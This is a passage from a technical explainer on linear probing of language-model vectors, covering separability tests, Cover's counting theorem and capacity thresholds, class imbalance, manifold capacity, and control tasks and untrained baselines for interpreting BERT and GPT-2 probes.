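The 1 on the right is for convenience, since if all the products are positive, we can multiply w and b by a number large enough to make every product at least 1. A linear-programming solver either finds values of w and b that satisfy all the inequalities or proves that none exist. For the training set of Marion and colleagues, the solver would handle 15,552 inequalities in 769 unknowns at each layer. Their probes already reached 100 percent, so they didn't need the solver, but it would be the natural next step for a probe that stopped at 99.9 percent.

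Candès and Sur used a slightly different program in simulations with 4,000 points. They required every product yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b) to be at least 0, kept all weights between −1 and 1, and maximised the sum of the products. Setting all weights to zero always satisfies these conditions and gives a sum of 0, so if the solver finds a larger sum, the data are completely or quasi-completely separated. The version with ≥ 1 detects only complete separation, which is the condition for a perfect probe.

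If no hyperplane separates the two classes, a point that lies in both of their convex hulls proves it. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A probe's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. So if a hyperplane separates the classes, every point in the hull of class 1 has a positive score and every point in the hull of class 0 has a negative one. A point in both hulls would need a score that is both positive and negative, so no hyperplane can separate classes whose hulls overlap.

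XOR is the simplest example. The hull of the class-1 corners, (0,1) and (1,0), is one diagonal of the square, and the hull of the class-0 corners is the other. The diagonals cross at (½, ½), so no line separates the classes. Conversely, if the hulls of two finite sets share no point, some hyperplane separates the sets. So there is always either a separator or a shared point, and each is easy to check once found.

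Paul Kirchberger proved in 1902 that if a set of points in d dimensions is not linearly separable, then some d + 2 of them are not separable either. In the plane, that is four points, as in XOR. BERT-base's [CLS] vector has 768 dimensions, so if the 15,552 training sentences had not been separable, at most 770 of them would have been enough to show it. Two are enough if the same sentence appears with both labels.

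### DirectProbe

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, based a method for studying language models on this test, partly because trained probes can be unreliable. On a task about the meaning of prepositions, the same classifier's accuracy varied by up to 8 percentage points between training runs.

DirectProbe starts with every training example as its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two closest clusters with the same label, unless the convex hull of the merged cluster would overlap the convex hull of a cluster with a different label. A linear program checks for overlap each time. The method stops when no more merges are possible.

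The final number of clusters shows whether the classes are separable. If the hulls of the complete classes don't overlap, no merge within a class can cause an overlap, and the method ends with one cluster per label. If it ends with more, the hulls of at least two classes overlap. The order of the merges can affect how many extra clusters there are, but not whether there are any.

Zhou and Srikumar applied this to part-of-speech tagging, a task with 17 labels such as noun and verb. They used the vectors of individual words, not [CLS]. As a check, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, and measured its accuracy on the training set. For BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and ELMo, the accuracy was 100 percent and DirectProbe found 17 clusters. For RoBERTa-large, the accuracy was 99.97 percent and DirectProbe found 1,487 clusters.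 RoBERTa is a later model with BERT's architecture, and ELMo is an older language model that is not a transformer.

The RoBERTa-large result shows why the second test is useful. A support vector machine could easily have scored 99.97 percent even if a linear separator existed, because these classifiers usually accept a few mistakes in exchange for smaller weights. The cluster count rules out that explanation, at least within the solver's numerical precision.

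Zhou and Srikumar found that the training data for all five tasks they studied were linearly separable in the last layer of BERT-base. But separability didn't make the tasks easy, and the best classifiers they could find, including small neural networks, reached test accuracies from 77.5 percent for the roles of prepositions to 93.6 percent for parts of speech.

They found that the distance between the convex hulls was more informative than separability alone. This distance is twice the margin of the maximum-margin separator. Across the 12 layers of BERT-base, the smallest distance between two classes rose and then fell, as did the accuracy of the best classifier. Fine-tuning the model on the preposition-role task increased the smallest distance from 0.778 to 4.231 and the accuracy from 77.5 to 81.6 percent. The distances are hard to compare directly, because doubling the length of every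 vector would double the distance without making the classes easier to tell apart. But the distance relative to the overall spread of the vectors could be used to rank the twelve layers that all reach 100 percent in Marion and colleagues' experiment.

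## Why does it matter how many examples there are per dimension?

Marion and colleagues' argument that the separation isn't due to chance depends on having many more training sentences (15,552) than dimensions (768). With 768 sentences and 15,552 dimensions, a perfect probe would have meant nothing. A line can separate three points in the plane under all eight possible labellings, provided the points don't all lie on one line, so finding a separating line shows nothing about the labels. As more points are added, a line can separate a smaller and smaller share of the possible labellings, so a separable labelling is less likely to arise by chance.

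Kuchelmeister (2024), in *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes*, traces the formula for this share to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Several authors proved equivalent results in the early 1960s, but the formula is usually named after Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965 as a theorem about pattern recognition.

### Cover's theorem

The theorem applies to N points in d dimensions that are in general position. When N is larger than d, this means that no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. In the plane, no three points may lie on one line. The number of linearly separable labellings is then exactly

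2·[C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is zero if k is larger than n. There are 2^N labellings in total. The formula contains only N and d, so the count is the same wherever the points lie, provided they are in general position.

The proof adds the points one at a time. To simplify it, we absorb the offset b by appending a constant 1 to every vector, so that each vector has D = d + 1 entries and the hyperplanes pass through the origin. Let F(N, D) be the number of separable labellings of N such vectors. We then add a new vector x.

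Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the larger set, because a hyperplane that separates the old points also puts x on one side or the other. (If x lies on the hyperplane, a slight tilt moves it off.) Some labellings allow either label for x. This happens exactly when some hyperplane separates the old points and also passes through x. Tilting such a hyperplane slightly one way or the other gives x either label and leaves the old labels unchanged. Conversely, suppose w₁ and w₂ both separate the old points, but w₁ gives x a positive score and w₂ a negative one. Every weighted average of w₁ and w₂ still separates the old points, since averaging two scores with the same sign doesn't change the sign. One of these averages gives x a score of zero, so its hyperplane passes through x.

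It remains to count the labellings that extend in both ways. The condition w·x = 0 removes one of the D adjustable numbers in w. Geometrically, we can flatten the space along the direction of x, which leaves the old points in D − 1 dimensions, where F(N, D−1) of their labellings are separable. Each of these counts twice in the larger set and every other separable labelling counts once, so

F(N+1, D) = F(N, D) + F(N, D−1)

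A single point can have either label, so F(1, D) = 2. With no adjustable numbers, no labeling is separable, so F(N, 0) = 0. The recursion is the same rule that generates Pascal's triangle, so the answer contains binomial coefficients. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, writes out the steps from the recursion to the sum.

For points in the plane, D is 3. Each entry below the first row is the sum of the entry above it and the entry to the left of that one. In the first column, the missing left entry counts as zero.

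| Points | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | All labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 |

Four points therefore have 8 + 6 = 14 separable labellings, which agrees with the formula, 2·(1 + 3 + 3). The square from the XOR example shows why the other two of the 16 labellings are not separable. Three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), have eight labellings, all separable. For six of them, a separating line can pass through (1,1), so the fourth corner can have either label. The other two give (0,0) one label and both (1,0) and (0,1) the other. No line through (1,1) can separate these, because (0,0) lies between (1,0) and (0,1) when viewed from (1,1). The four corners are then separable only if (1,1) has the same label as (1,0) and (0,1). The opposite label produces XOR or its reverse.

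If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, a line can still separate 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are the labellings in which the inner point has a different label from all three corners.

### The threshold at two examples per dimension

Dividing Cover's count by 2^N gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. This equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. With d + 1 or fewer points, there are at most d tosses, so the probability is 1. The expected number of heads is (N − 1)/2, which passes d when N is about 2d. The probability of separability therefore drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around two examples per dimension.

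For BERT-base, with d = 768, the formula gives these values:

| Examples N | N/d | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|---|
| 769 | 1.0 | all |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | all but about 1 in 10^68 |
| 1,400 | 1.8 | 99.99% |
| 1,538 | 2.0 | exactly half |
| 1,700 | 2.2 | 0.004% |
| 2,000 | 2.6 | about 10^−25 |
| 15,552 | 20.3 | about 2 × 10^−3355 |

A linear probe can score perfectly by chance even when there are more examples than dimensions. For example, BERT-base's [CLS] vector has 768 dimensions, but a perfect score on 1,000 sentences is no evidence against chance, because almost any other labels would have given the same score.

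The threshold is at 2d rather than d because a classifier only has to get the sign of each score right. If the scores had to equal chosen numbers, such as +1 and −1, each example would give one equation in d + 1 unknowns, and with more than d + 1 examples the equations would generally have no solution. In *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding*, Baldi and Vershynin (2021) make this comparison between linear maps, which must match their targets exactly, and threshold functions, which can fit many more examples.

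Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, describes the threshold as a waiting time. Points arrive one by one, each labeled by a coin flip, until no hyperplane separates the two classes. The largest number of points that can still be separated averages twice the number of adjustable weights, which is 1,538 for a probe on BERT-base, with a standard deviation of about 39. Cover therefore proposed two examples per adjustable weight as the natural "separating capacity" of a linear classifier. His result confirmed a conjecture that the engineer Koford had based on experiments.

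Capacity depends on the number of adjustable weights, so it changes with the choice of vector and probe. For a 4,096-dimensional vector, the halfway point is 8,194 examples. If we joined the [CLS] vectors of all twelve BERT layers end to end, the result would have 9,216 dimensions and a halfway point of 18,434, so 15,552 sentences would be too few to rule out chance. Cover also extended the theorem to curved boundaries, as long as their equations are linear in the adjustable weights. A quadratic probe on 768 dimensions has 296,065 weights. If the vectors satisfied the corresponding version of general position, the probe could fit any labelling of the 15,552 sentences, so a perfect score would not be evidence of what the model has learned.

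The argument also works for imperfect scores. Suppose a linear probe gets 85 percent of the 15,552 training examples right. The labels then differ from some separable labelling in at most 2,332 places. Multiplying the number of separable labellings by the number of ways to change up to 2,332 labels gives an upper limit on how many labellings allow such a score. That limit is still less than one in 10^499 of all labellings. A training accuracy of 99 percent doesn't prove that the classes are separable, but with this many examples it rules out chance as convincingly, for practical purposes, as a perfect score does.

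### 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) gives an example far below the threshold. Frank probed the last-token vectors of language models on 48 prompts, 24 about topics that are politically sensitive in China and 24 matched controls on other topics. In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, these vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so there was about one prompt for every 85 dimensions. The probe was a ridge classifier, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights.

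Frank's probes reached 100 percent training accuracy at every layer probed in all nine models tested. That alone doesn't show that the models have a special representation of political sensitivity, because on Qwen3-8B the probe also scored 100 percent at separating food from technology and geography from music, with only 16 prompts per pair of topics.

Frank then shuffled the labels of the 48 prompts at random 200 times, retraining the probe each time. From layer 3 onwards, the probe still reached 100 percent training accuracy. This follows from Cover's theorem, since 48 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions are linearly separable under every labelling. The same should hold for the earliest layers, but accuracy was lower there. This may be because of the penalty or because some prompts' vectors are still almost identical in those layers.

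For cross-validation, Frank divided the prompts into six parts, trained the probe on five and tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Accuracy then fell to about 50 percent with shuffled labels, but was between 73 and 100 percent with the real labels across eight models. If the 48 predictions were independent coin tosses, at least 35 of them, or 73 percent, would be right only about once in a thousand tries.

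Cover's work also explains why training accuracy and held-out accuracy can differ like this. He called a new point ambiguous if some separators of the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. By the argument used in the recursion, this happens when a separating hyperplane can pass through the new point. A new point is therefore ambiguous for a fraction F(N, D−1)/F(N, D) of the separable labellings of N points. For 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions this ratio is 1, so every further prompt is ambiguous however the 48 are labelled.

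The share falls slowly as N grows. With 768 dimensions, it is still about 96 percent at 1,538 examples and about 5 percent at 15,552. These figures are for random separable labellings. Cover noted that in practice, points of the same category tend to bunch together and training methods tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between the classes. Both help, and the figures leave them out. Both probably helped Frank's probes classify held-out prompts when the labels were real. Shuffling the labels destroys the bunching by category, so the probe learns nothing that applies to the held-out prompts.

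Frank concludes from the cross-validation that the models encode a general concept of political sensitivity. The comparison with shuffled labels supports a weaker claim, that the real labels are related to the vectors in a way that carries over to other prompts from the same collection. The perfect training score could not establish this.

A shuffled-label test uses the actual vectors and needs no assumption about their geometry, but the number of shuffles limits its resolution. If the real labels beat all of 200 shuffles, we can only conclude that a result this good would occur by chance at most about once in 201 times. Cover's formula gives far smaller probabilities, but its exact count assumes that the vectors are in general position.

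### Points that are not in general position

Points drawn independently from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability 1, as long as no hyperplane has positive probability. The [CLS] vectors of sentences built from templates may not be in general position, because the sentences share most of their words. The vectors could lie in a low-dimensional subspace or satisfy exact linear relations. One might worry that this makes accidental separation easier than Cover's formula suggests.

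Points that are not in general position have fewer separable labellings. Three points on a line have six instead of eight, because no line can separate the middle point from the other two. Adding a fourth point off that line gives 12 instead of 14. A lemma in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives Cover's number as the upper limit for any set of N points in d dimensions, whether or not they are in general position.

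Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, narrow the count down further with two measures of how degenerate the points are. The rank r is the number of dimensions that the vectors span. The Kruskal rank s is the largest number such that any s of the vectors are linearly independent. If the two are equal, the number of separable labellings is exactly F(N, r). If s is smaller than r but not zero, the number lies strictly between F(N, s) and F(N, r). For a probe with an offset, we compute both ranks after appending the constant 1 to each vector. In the example of four points with three on a line, s is 2 and r is 3, so the count must lie strictly between 8 and 14, and it is 12.

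The [CLS] vectors at layer 0 of BERT are the extreme case, because they are identical for every sentence. Both ranks are 1, so a linear probe can produce only F(N, 1) = 2 labellings, the two that put every sentence in the same class.

Häberle and Bölcskei also extend Cover's capacity to data with low-dimensional structure. They divide such data into components and prove that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. If the [CLS] vectors of the template sentences filled only a 100-dimensional subspace, for example, the halfway point would fall from 1,538 sentences to 202, and the probability of separating 15,552 randomly labelled sentences would fall from 2 × 10^−3355 to about 10^−4420. Using the full 768 dimensions is therefore the cautious choice, since it would overestimate this probability for such data.

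For the same reason, we can predict the result of a shuffled-label test on those sentences without running it. Shuffling keeps the class sizes fixed, which slightly changes the calculation. If the classes are the same size, at most about 4 in 10^3353 shuffles would produce linearly separable classes.

In practice, vectors rarely lie exactly in a smaller subspace. Small variations in the remaining directions restore the full rank, and Cover's exact count applies again. But a separator that relies on those small variations leaves only a narrow gap between the classes and needs very large weights, which a penalised probe avoids. A formula by the physicist Elizabeth Gardner shows how much a wider gap reduces the capacity. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, gives it for random vectors whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, when every point must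 be at least a distance κ from the hyperplane:

capacity = 1 / ∫ (t + κ)² φ(t) dt, with t running from −κ to infinity

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. With κ = 0 the capacity is 2 points per dimension, which is Cover's result for large d. With κ = 0.5 it is 0.96, and with κ = 1 it is 0.52. A perfect probe with a wide margin is thus harder to get by chance than a bare separation. Gardner used the non-rigorous replica method, but mathematicians later proved the results for the separable regime, according to Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU networks*.

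### When one class is rare

Cover's formula counts every labelling equally, and most labellings of many points split them into two classes of about the same size. Many probing data sets are less balanced. If only one sentence in a hundred has the property a researcher is looking for, the relevant comparison is with random labels in the same proportion, which are much easier to separate than balanced ones.

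In the extreme case, one example belongs to class 1 and all the others to class 0. In high dimensions, a random point usually lies at a corner of the cloud of points, so a hyperplane can separate it from the rest. Baldi and Vershynin base part of their proof on a stronger form of this fact. Even quite large groups of random points form a face of the cloud's convex hull, and a hyperplane can separate any such group from all the other points.

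Chung extends Gardner's formula to this situation. Let f be the share of the rare class, and let g(κ) be the integral above, so that the capacity with balanced classes is 1/g(κ). Without a required margin, the capacity with rare labels is

1 / [f·g(b) + (1 − f)·g(−b)]

with the offset b chosen to make the result as large as possible. For f = ½ the best offset is zero and the capacity is 2. If the rare class makes up 10 percent of the examples, the capacity is about 3.9 points per dimension, and at 1 percent it is about 19.

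That last value is close to the 20.3 sentences per dimension in the BERT experiment. With 15,552 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the formula puts the threshold at a share of about 0.9 percent, or some 145 examples of the rare class. Baldi and Vershynin proved a simpler threshold for Gaussian vectors, which holds in the limit when N is much larger than d:

2·N·f·ln(N/d) = d

Randomly assigned labels are almost certainly linearly separable if the class of interest makes up less than a certain share of the examples, and almost certainly not if it makes up more. With 20 examples per dimension, that threshold is about 0.8 percent. So even 20 examples per dimension can be too few for separability to show that the model has learned the class, if fewer than one example in a hundred belongs to it.

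This effect depends on the offset. Kuchelmeister points out that class imbalance doesn't change the probability of separation by chance if the vectors are distributed symmetrically around the origin and the hyperplane must pass through it. Such a hyperplane tends to have half of the points on each side, whatever their labels. With an offset, the hyperplane can move to the edge of the cloud of points and leave most of them on one side.

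Kuchelmeister reports a bound by Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser that gives a practical rule without assuming Gaussian vectors. It assumes only that the labels are independent of the vectors and that the vectors come from a continuous distribution. If the rare class makes up at least 3(d + 1)/N of the examples, the probability of separation is less than 1 in 2^(d+1). With 768 dimensions, that probability is below 10^−231, and balanced classes require 4,614 examples. With 15,552 examples, the rule covers any rare class with a share of at least 15 percent. The rule is much stricter than Gardner's threshold because it has to hold for many more kinds of data.

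### What the calculation rejects

The calculation tests the hypothesis that the labels are unrelated to the vectors, as if someone had tossed a coin for each sentence. For the 15,552 training sentences, it leaves no realistic doubt that the hypothesis is false. Probing twelve layers instead of one doesn't change that, because it raises the chance of an accidental success at most twelvefold.

But 2 × 10^−3355 is not the probability that BERT failed to learn sentiment. Suppose we pick a random w and b and label each sentence by the sign of w·h + b, where h is the sentence's [CLS] vector. These labels are separable by construction, but they stand for no concept. Labels assigned at random would be separable with a probability of at most 2 × 10^−3355, so we can rule out chance here too, and correctly, because we computed the labels from the vectors.

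Cover's count for 15,552 independent labels also assumes one coin toss per sentence. In the template data, the label depends only on the decisive adjective. If the coin were tossed once per adjective instead, there would be only as many independent labels as adjectives, however many sentences the templates produce. Cover's count for 15,552 labels then wouldn't apply, and a probe that can tell the adjectives apart might fit the arbitrary labels perfectly.

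Adding more sentences from the same templates doesn't solve this problem. Going from 2,000 examples to 15,552 lowers the probability of separation by chance from 10^−25 to 10^−3355, but it doesn't help distinguish a learned concept from any other rule that the labels might follow.

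## Can the data be separable if the model has not learned the concept?

The data can be separable even if the model has not learned the concept. In template data, the labels may depend on only a few words, and a probe that can tell those words apart can fit any rule about them, including rules that have nothing to do with meaning. Even layers with random weights may make the words distinguishable.

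### 15,625 sentences, five decisive words

Suppose a template has six slots with five possible words each. It produces 5^6 = 15,625 sentences, about as many as Marion and colleagues used for training. Suppose also that the summary vector is a sum with one term per slot:

h = a₁(word 1) + a₂(word 2) + … + a₆(word 6)

There are 30 term vectors, one for each combination of slot and word, and we assume they are linearly independent. A first-layer attention head whose weights depended only on the slot would produce a sum of this form.

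Changing one word moves h by the difference between two term vectors from the same slot. Each slot has four independent differences, so all 15,625 vectors lie in a flat subspace of 24 dimensions (6 slots × 4 differences), even if h has 768 entries.

If the sixth slot decides the label and its words are "nice", "cute", "clean", "dirty" and "mean", there are 2^5 = 32 ways to assign two classes to the five words, and a linear probe can fit any of them perfectly. We need w·a₆(word) to be +1 for the words in one class and −1 for those in the other, and w·a(word) to be 0 for every word in the other five slots. These are 30 equations in 768 unknowns, and they have a solution because the term vectors are linearly independent. Every sentence then gets a score of +1 or −1.

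One of the 32 labellings is sentiment, with "nice", "cute" and "clean" against "dirty" and "mean". Another is word length, with the four-letter words "nice", "cute" and "mean" against the five-letter words "clean" and "dirty". The probe scores 100 percent on both. If the term vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the two labellings also have the same margin, since both split the words three to two. Separability here shows that the sixth word can be decoded, but not that the model groups the words by sentiment.

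Cover's count is still correct for these vectors. If we chose each sentence's label by a coin toss, the labels would be separable with a probability of less than 10^−4626. But if the labels depend only on the word in one slot, five coin tosses, one for each word, decide them all, and every outcome is separable. Some labellings could be inseparable only if that slot had more words. With 768 dimensions, every labelling of the slot would remain separable up to about 750 words, far more than the short lists in the BERT experiment contain.

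### What swapping two adjectives rules out

The BERT result rules out one simple explanation, that [CLS] holds only a bag of words, a record of which words occur but not where. This would be the case if each word contributed the same vector wherever it stood. Swapping "dirty" and "nice" between the two sentences would then flip the label without changing the [CLS] vector. If each adjective is positive half the time, independently of the other, the two disagree in half of the examples. The best classifier would have to guess on those and score 75 percent overall. The probes of Marion and colleagues scored 100 percent on their training set, so [CLS] must contain information about which sentence an adjective belongs to.

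Recovering the sentiment of the animal's adjective requires some sensitivity to word order, but not necessarily training. Let s₁ be +1 or −1 for the sentiment of the city's adjective, and s₂ the same for the animal's. Suppose one attention head gives the first adjective twice the weight of the second and outputs 2s₁ + s₂, while another weights them equally and outputs s₁ + s₂. A probe can double the second output and subtract the first, which leaves s₂. This works if the heads weight the two positions in different proportions, as heads with random parameters usually do. In a real head the attention weights also depend on the words, so the cancellation would be less exact. With so few adjectives, the probe can also find a direction that gives each one the right sign, even if the word vectors are random.

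The result also doesn't show that [CLS] singles out the relevant adjective. In the slot example, all six words are equally decodable. Nothing in BERT's training marked the second sentence as the one that matters. A probe for the sentiment of the first sentence, trained on the same vectors, would show whether [CLS] stores both adjectives or mainly one.

### Counting clusters instead of points

If all sentences with the same decisive adjective must share a label, it makes sense to count clusters of vectors instead of individual vectors. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) extended the theory of random labels from points to such clusters, which they call manifolds. Their motivating example is the brain's set of responses to one dog seen from every angle. Manifold capacity is the largest number of randomly labelled clusters per dimension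 that a hyperplane can typically separate with each cluster entirely on one side.

Two extreme cases give limits for the capacity. If the clusters shrink to points, Cover's result applies and the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each cluster fills an entire flat subspace of D dimensions. A hyperplane can keep such a subspace on one side only if it runs parallel to it, so w must be orthogonal to all D directions. If the P clusters extend in unrelated directions, this uses up P·D of the d dimensions, and the problem becomes one of separating P points in the remaining d − P·D. Setting P equal to twice that number gives a capacity of

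P/d = 2/(1 + 2D)

The slot example has five clusters, one for each word in the sixth slot, with 3,125 sentences each. The other five slots make every cluster vary in D = 20 dimensions. The formula gives 0.049 clusters per dimension, or about 37 clusters in 768 dimensions, so five are easy to separate whatever their labels. The true limit is much higher because the clusters are shifted copies of one another and so vary in the same 20 directions. That leaves 748 dimensions, enough to separate about 1,500 randomly labelled clusters.

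Real clusters have a limited size and fall between the two extremes. Chung and colleagues summarise each cluster by its effective dimension, D, and its effective radius, measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Capacity drops from high to low around a radius proportional to 1/√D. As with single points, a rare class is easier to separate by chance, but only if the clusters are small enough. In an earlier thesis, Chung found that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, reshapes its object clusters in a way that raises capacity.

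*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) describes how to measure capacity in a language model. The procedure takes 20 examples from each cluster, assigns a random label to each cluster, and checks whether a hyperplane separates the clusters by label. It repeats this for 51 random labellings and searches for the number of dimensions at which half of the labellings are separable. Capacity is the number of clusters divided by that number of dimensions. The measurement leaves out the embedding layer, where different clusters can contain the same point.

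This procedure reduces the number of dimensions until separation starts to fail, so it could distinguish BERT's twelve layers even though the full [CLS] vectors are separable at all of them. A high capacity would mean that each adjective's sentences form a compact cluster, well spaced from the others. Because the test uses random labels, capacity would not indicate whether positive adjectives are close to each other.

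### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random word labels to measure how much a probe can memorise in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its vector, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

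They tested this on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the control task. With such a probe, high accuracy is weak evidence of how the vectors represent grammar. But even the linear probe learned the arbitrary tags of most words. Smaller hidden layers reliably increased selectivity, but dropout did not, although it was then the most popular way to restrain probes. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the probe during training.

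The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

The linear probe's selectivity of 26 points depends on the size of the vocabulary, so it doesn't show that linear probes are safe from memorisation in general. A newspaper corpus has far more distinct words than a vector has dimensions, so a linear probe can't memorise a tag for every word. But it can memorise labels for a few adjectives when the vectors have 768 dimensions.

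### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs a baseline but object to using the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. A look-up table can therefore solve the task without any training, by returning the tag a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. They also question why a probe should be penalised for memorising, since learning a language includes memorising words.

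They argue more broadly that extracting a property and learning the task are the same thing if the aim is to measure information. If different sentences always get different vectors, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. The same would hold for an untrained network that gives every sentence its own vector. On this view, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available and compare its results before and after a control function removes part of the information from the vector. The difference, called the gain, measures how much the removed part contributes.

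Pimentel and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. For English parts of speech, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits without any vector, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so context added only 0.16 bits of information. BERT beat fastText on this task in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but never by more than about 12 percent of the total uncertainty.

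This method makes the word-swap argument more precise. If the two adjectives are independent and each is positive half the time, a bag of words leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the label. A [CLS] vector that determines the label therefore has a gain of half a bit over the bag of words. But it has no gain over a list that marks each word with its sentence, because that list already determines the label.

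Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that success on a control task does not depend only on the probe. They gave each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and trained a linear probe to predict the tags from GPT-2's vectors. The probe reached 48.75 percent accuracy on the trained model, but only 35.76 percent after they reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values. The probe and tags were the same in both cases, so control accuracy also depends on how easily the vectors reveal word identity.

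That makes it hard to interpret selectivity as a property of the probe alone. Selectivity still addresses the problem in the slot example, where we want to know whether a probe does better on a meaningful grouping of words than on an arbitrary one.

### A control task for [CLS]

For the BERT experiment, the control task should assign random classes to the adjectives rather than to the sentences. Each training sentence gets the class of its decisive adjective, and the researcher trains the same probe, with the same penalty, on the same [CLS] vectors. If there are eight adjectives, four of them positive, there are 35 ways to split them into two groups of four. One split matches sentiment, and the other 34 are controls.

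If the slot example is a good guide, the probe will reach 100 percent on all 35 splits, and its selectivity on the training set will be zero. The margins could still differ. If BERT places positive adjectives near each other, the sentiment split should have a wider margin than most of the others. If its margin were the widest of the 35, that would be modest evidence that sentiment shapes the vectors. But an arbitrary split would have a 1 in 35 chance of having the widest margin, and generating more sentences from the templates wouldn't change that. Testing the probe on adjectives that are not in the training data allows a stronger comparison, because a random class can't carry over to a new word.

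Many controls that use random labels don't test whether a probe is relying on memorised words. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigned random labels to 1,000 individual examples in each of three vision-language models. The probes' average accuracy on held-out examples was 48 to 49 percent, compared with 99 percent or more at the best layer for the real distinctions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports selectivity, but shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control accuracy also stays at the baseline. Labels assigned in these ways don't depend on the words, so a probe can't predict them on new examples even if it has memorised every word. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) keeps the labels and replaces BERT's vectors with random vectors of the same size. These vectors don't identify words either, so higher accuracy with BERT's vectors doesn't show that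 they contain more than word identity.

Another approach is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a classifier based on counts of character sequences and adds a shuffled-label control. To detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training, *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

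On the template sentences, that text-only classifier can count how often "dirty" occurs and subtract how often the phrase "city is dirty" occurs. The result is 1 if "dirty" describes the animal and 0 otherwise. The classifier can do the same for each adjective, then add the results for positive adjectives and subtract those for negative ones. The total gives the correct label for every training sentence. This is a linear classifier on word and phrase counts, so the training data are linearly separable without BERT.

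### Comparing trained and untrained models

An untrained baseline applies the same probe to the same architecture with random weights. If the probe does as well there as on the trained model, its success on the trained model is no evidence that the model learned the concept. A control task can't replace this comparison, because it changes the labels and keeps the trained vectors.

The GPT-2 experiment of Li and colleagues combines both. These are the accuracies of their linear probe on the vectors of individual words:

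| GPT-2 | Real tags | Random tag per word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Untrained | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |

Always choosing the most common real tag would score 12.58 percent, so the untrained vectors contained a good deal of information that the probe could use. Nearly all of it was word identity, since the probe did almost as well on arbitrary tags. Training raised the accuracy by 51 points on the real tags and by 13 on the arbitrary ones, so the improvement on the real tags can't come only from making words easier to recognise.

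For BERT's [CLS] vector, the corresponding table would have one column for sentiment and one for random adjective classes. Both rows might show 100 percent in both columns, in which case training the probes on fewer sentences would help. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that small training sets bring out the difference between trained and random representations.

Trained and untrained models also differ under a stricter test. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for single dimensions whose sign distinguishes the words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. In trained language models, they found at least one dimension that did this well enough for nearly all of the 175 concepts they tested, such as animals and emotions, compared with 0 to 11 concepts in untrained models.

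A linear probe could still succeed on the untrained models, because it can combine all dimensions with any weights. Mistral 7B, one of the models in the study, has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The concepts in the study had at most 50 words each, and by Baldi and Vershynin's threshold for rare classes, a hyperplane could separate almost any 50 tokens from the rest.

### How random layers can separate classes

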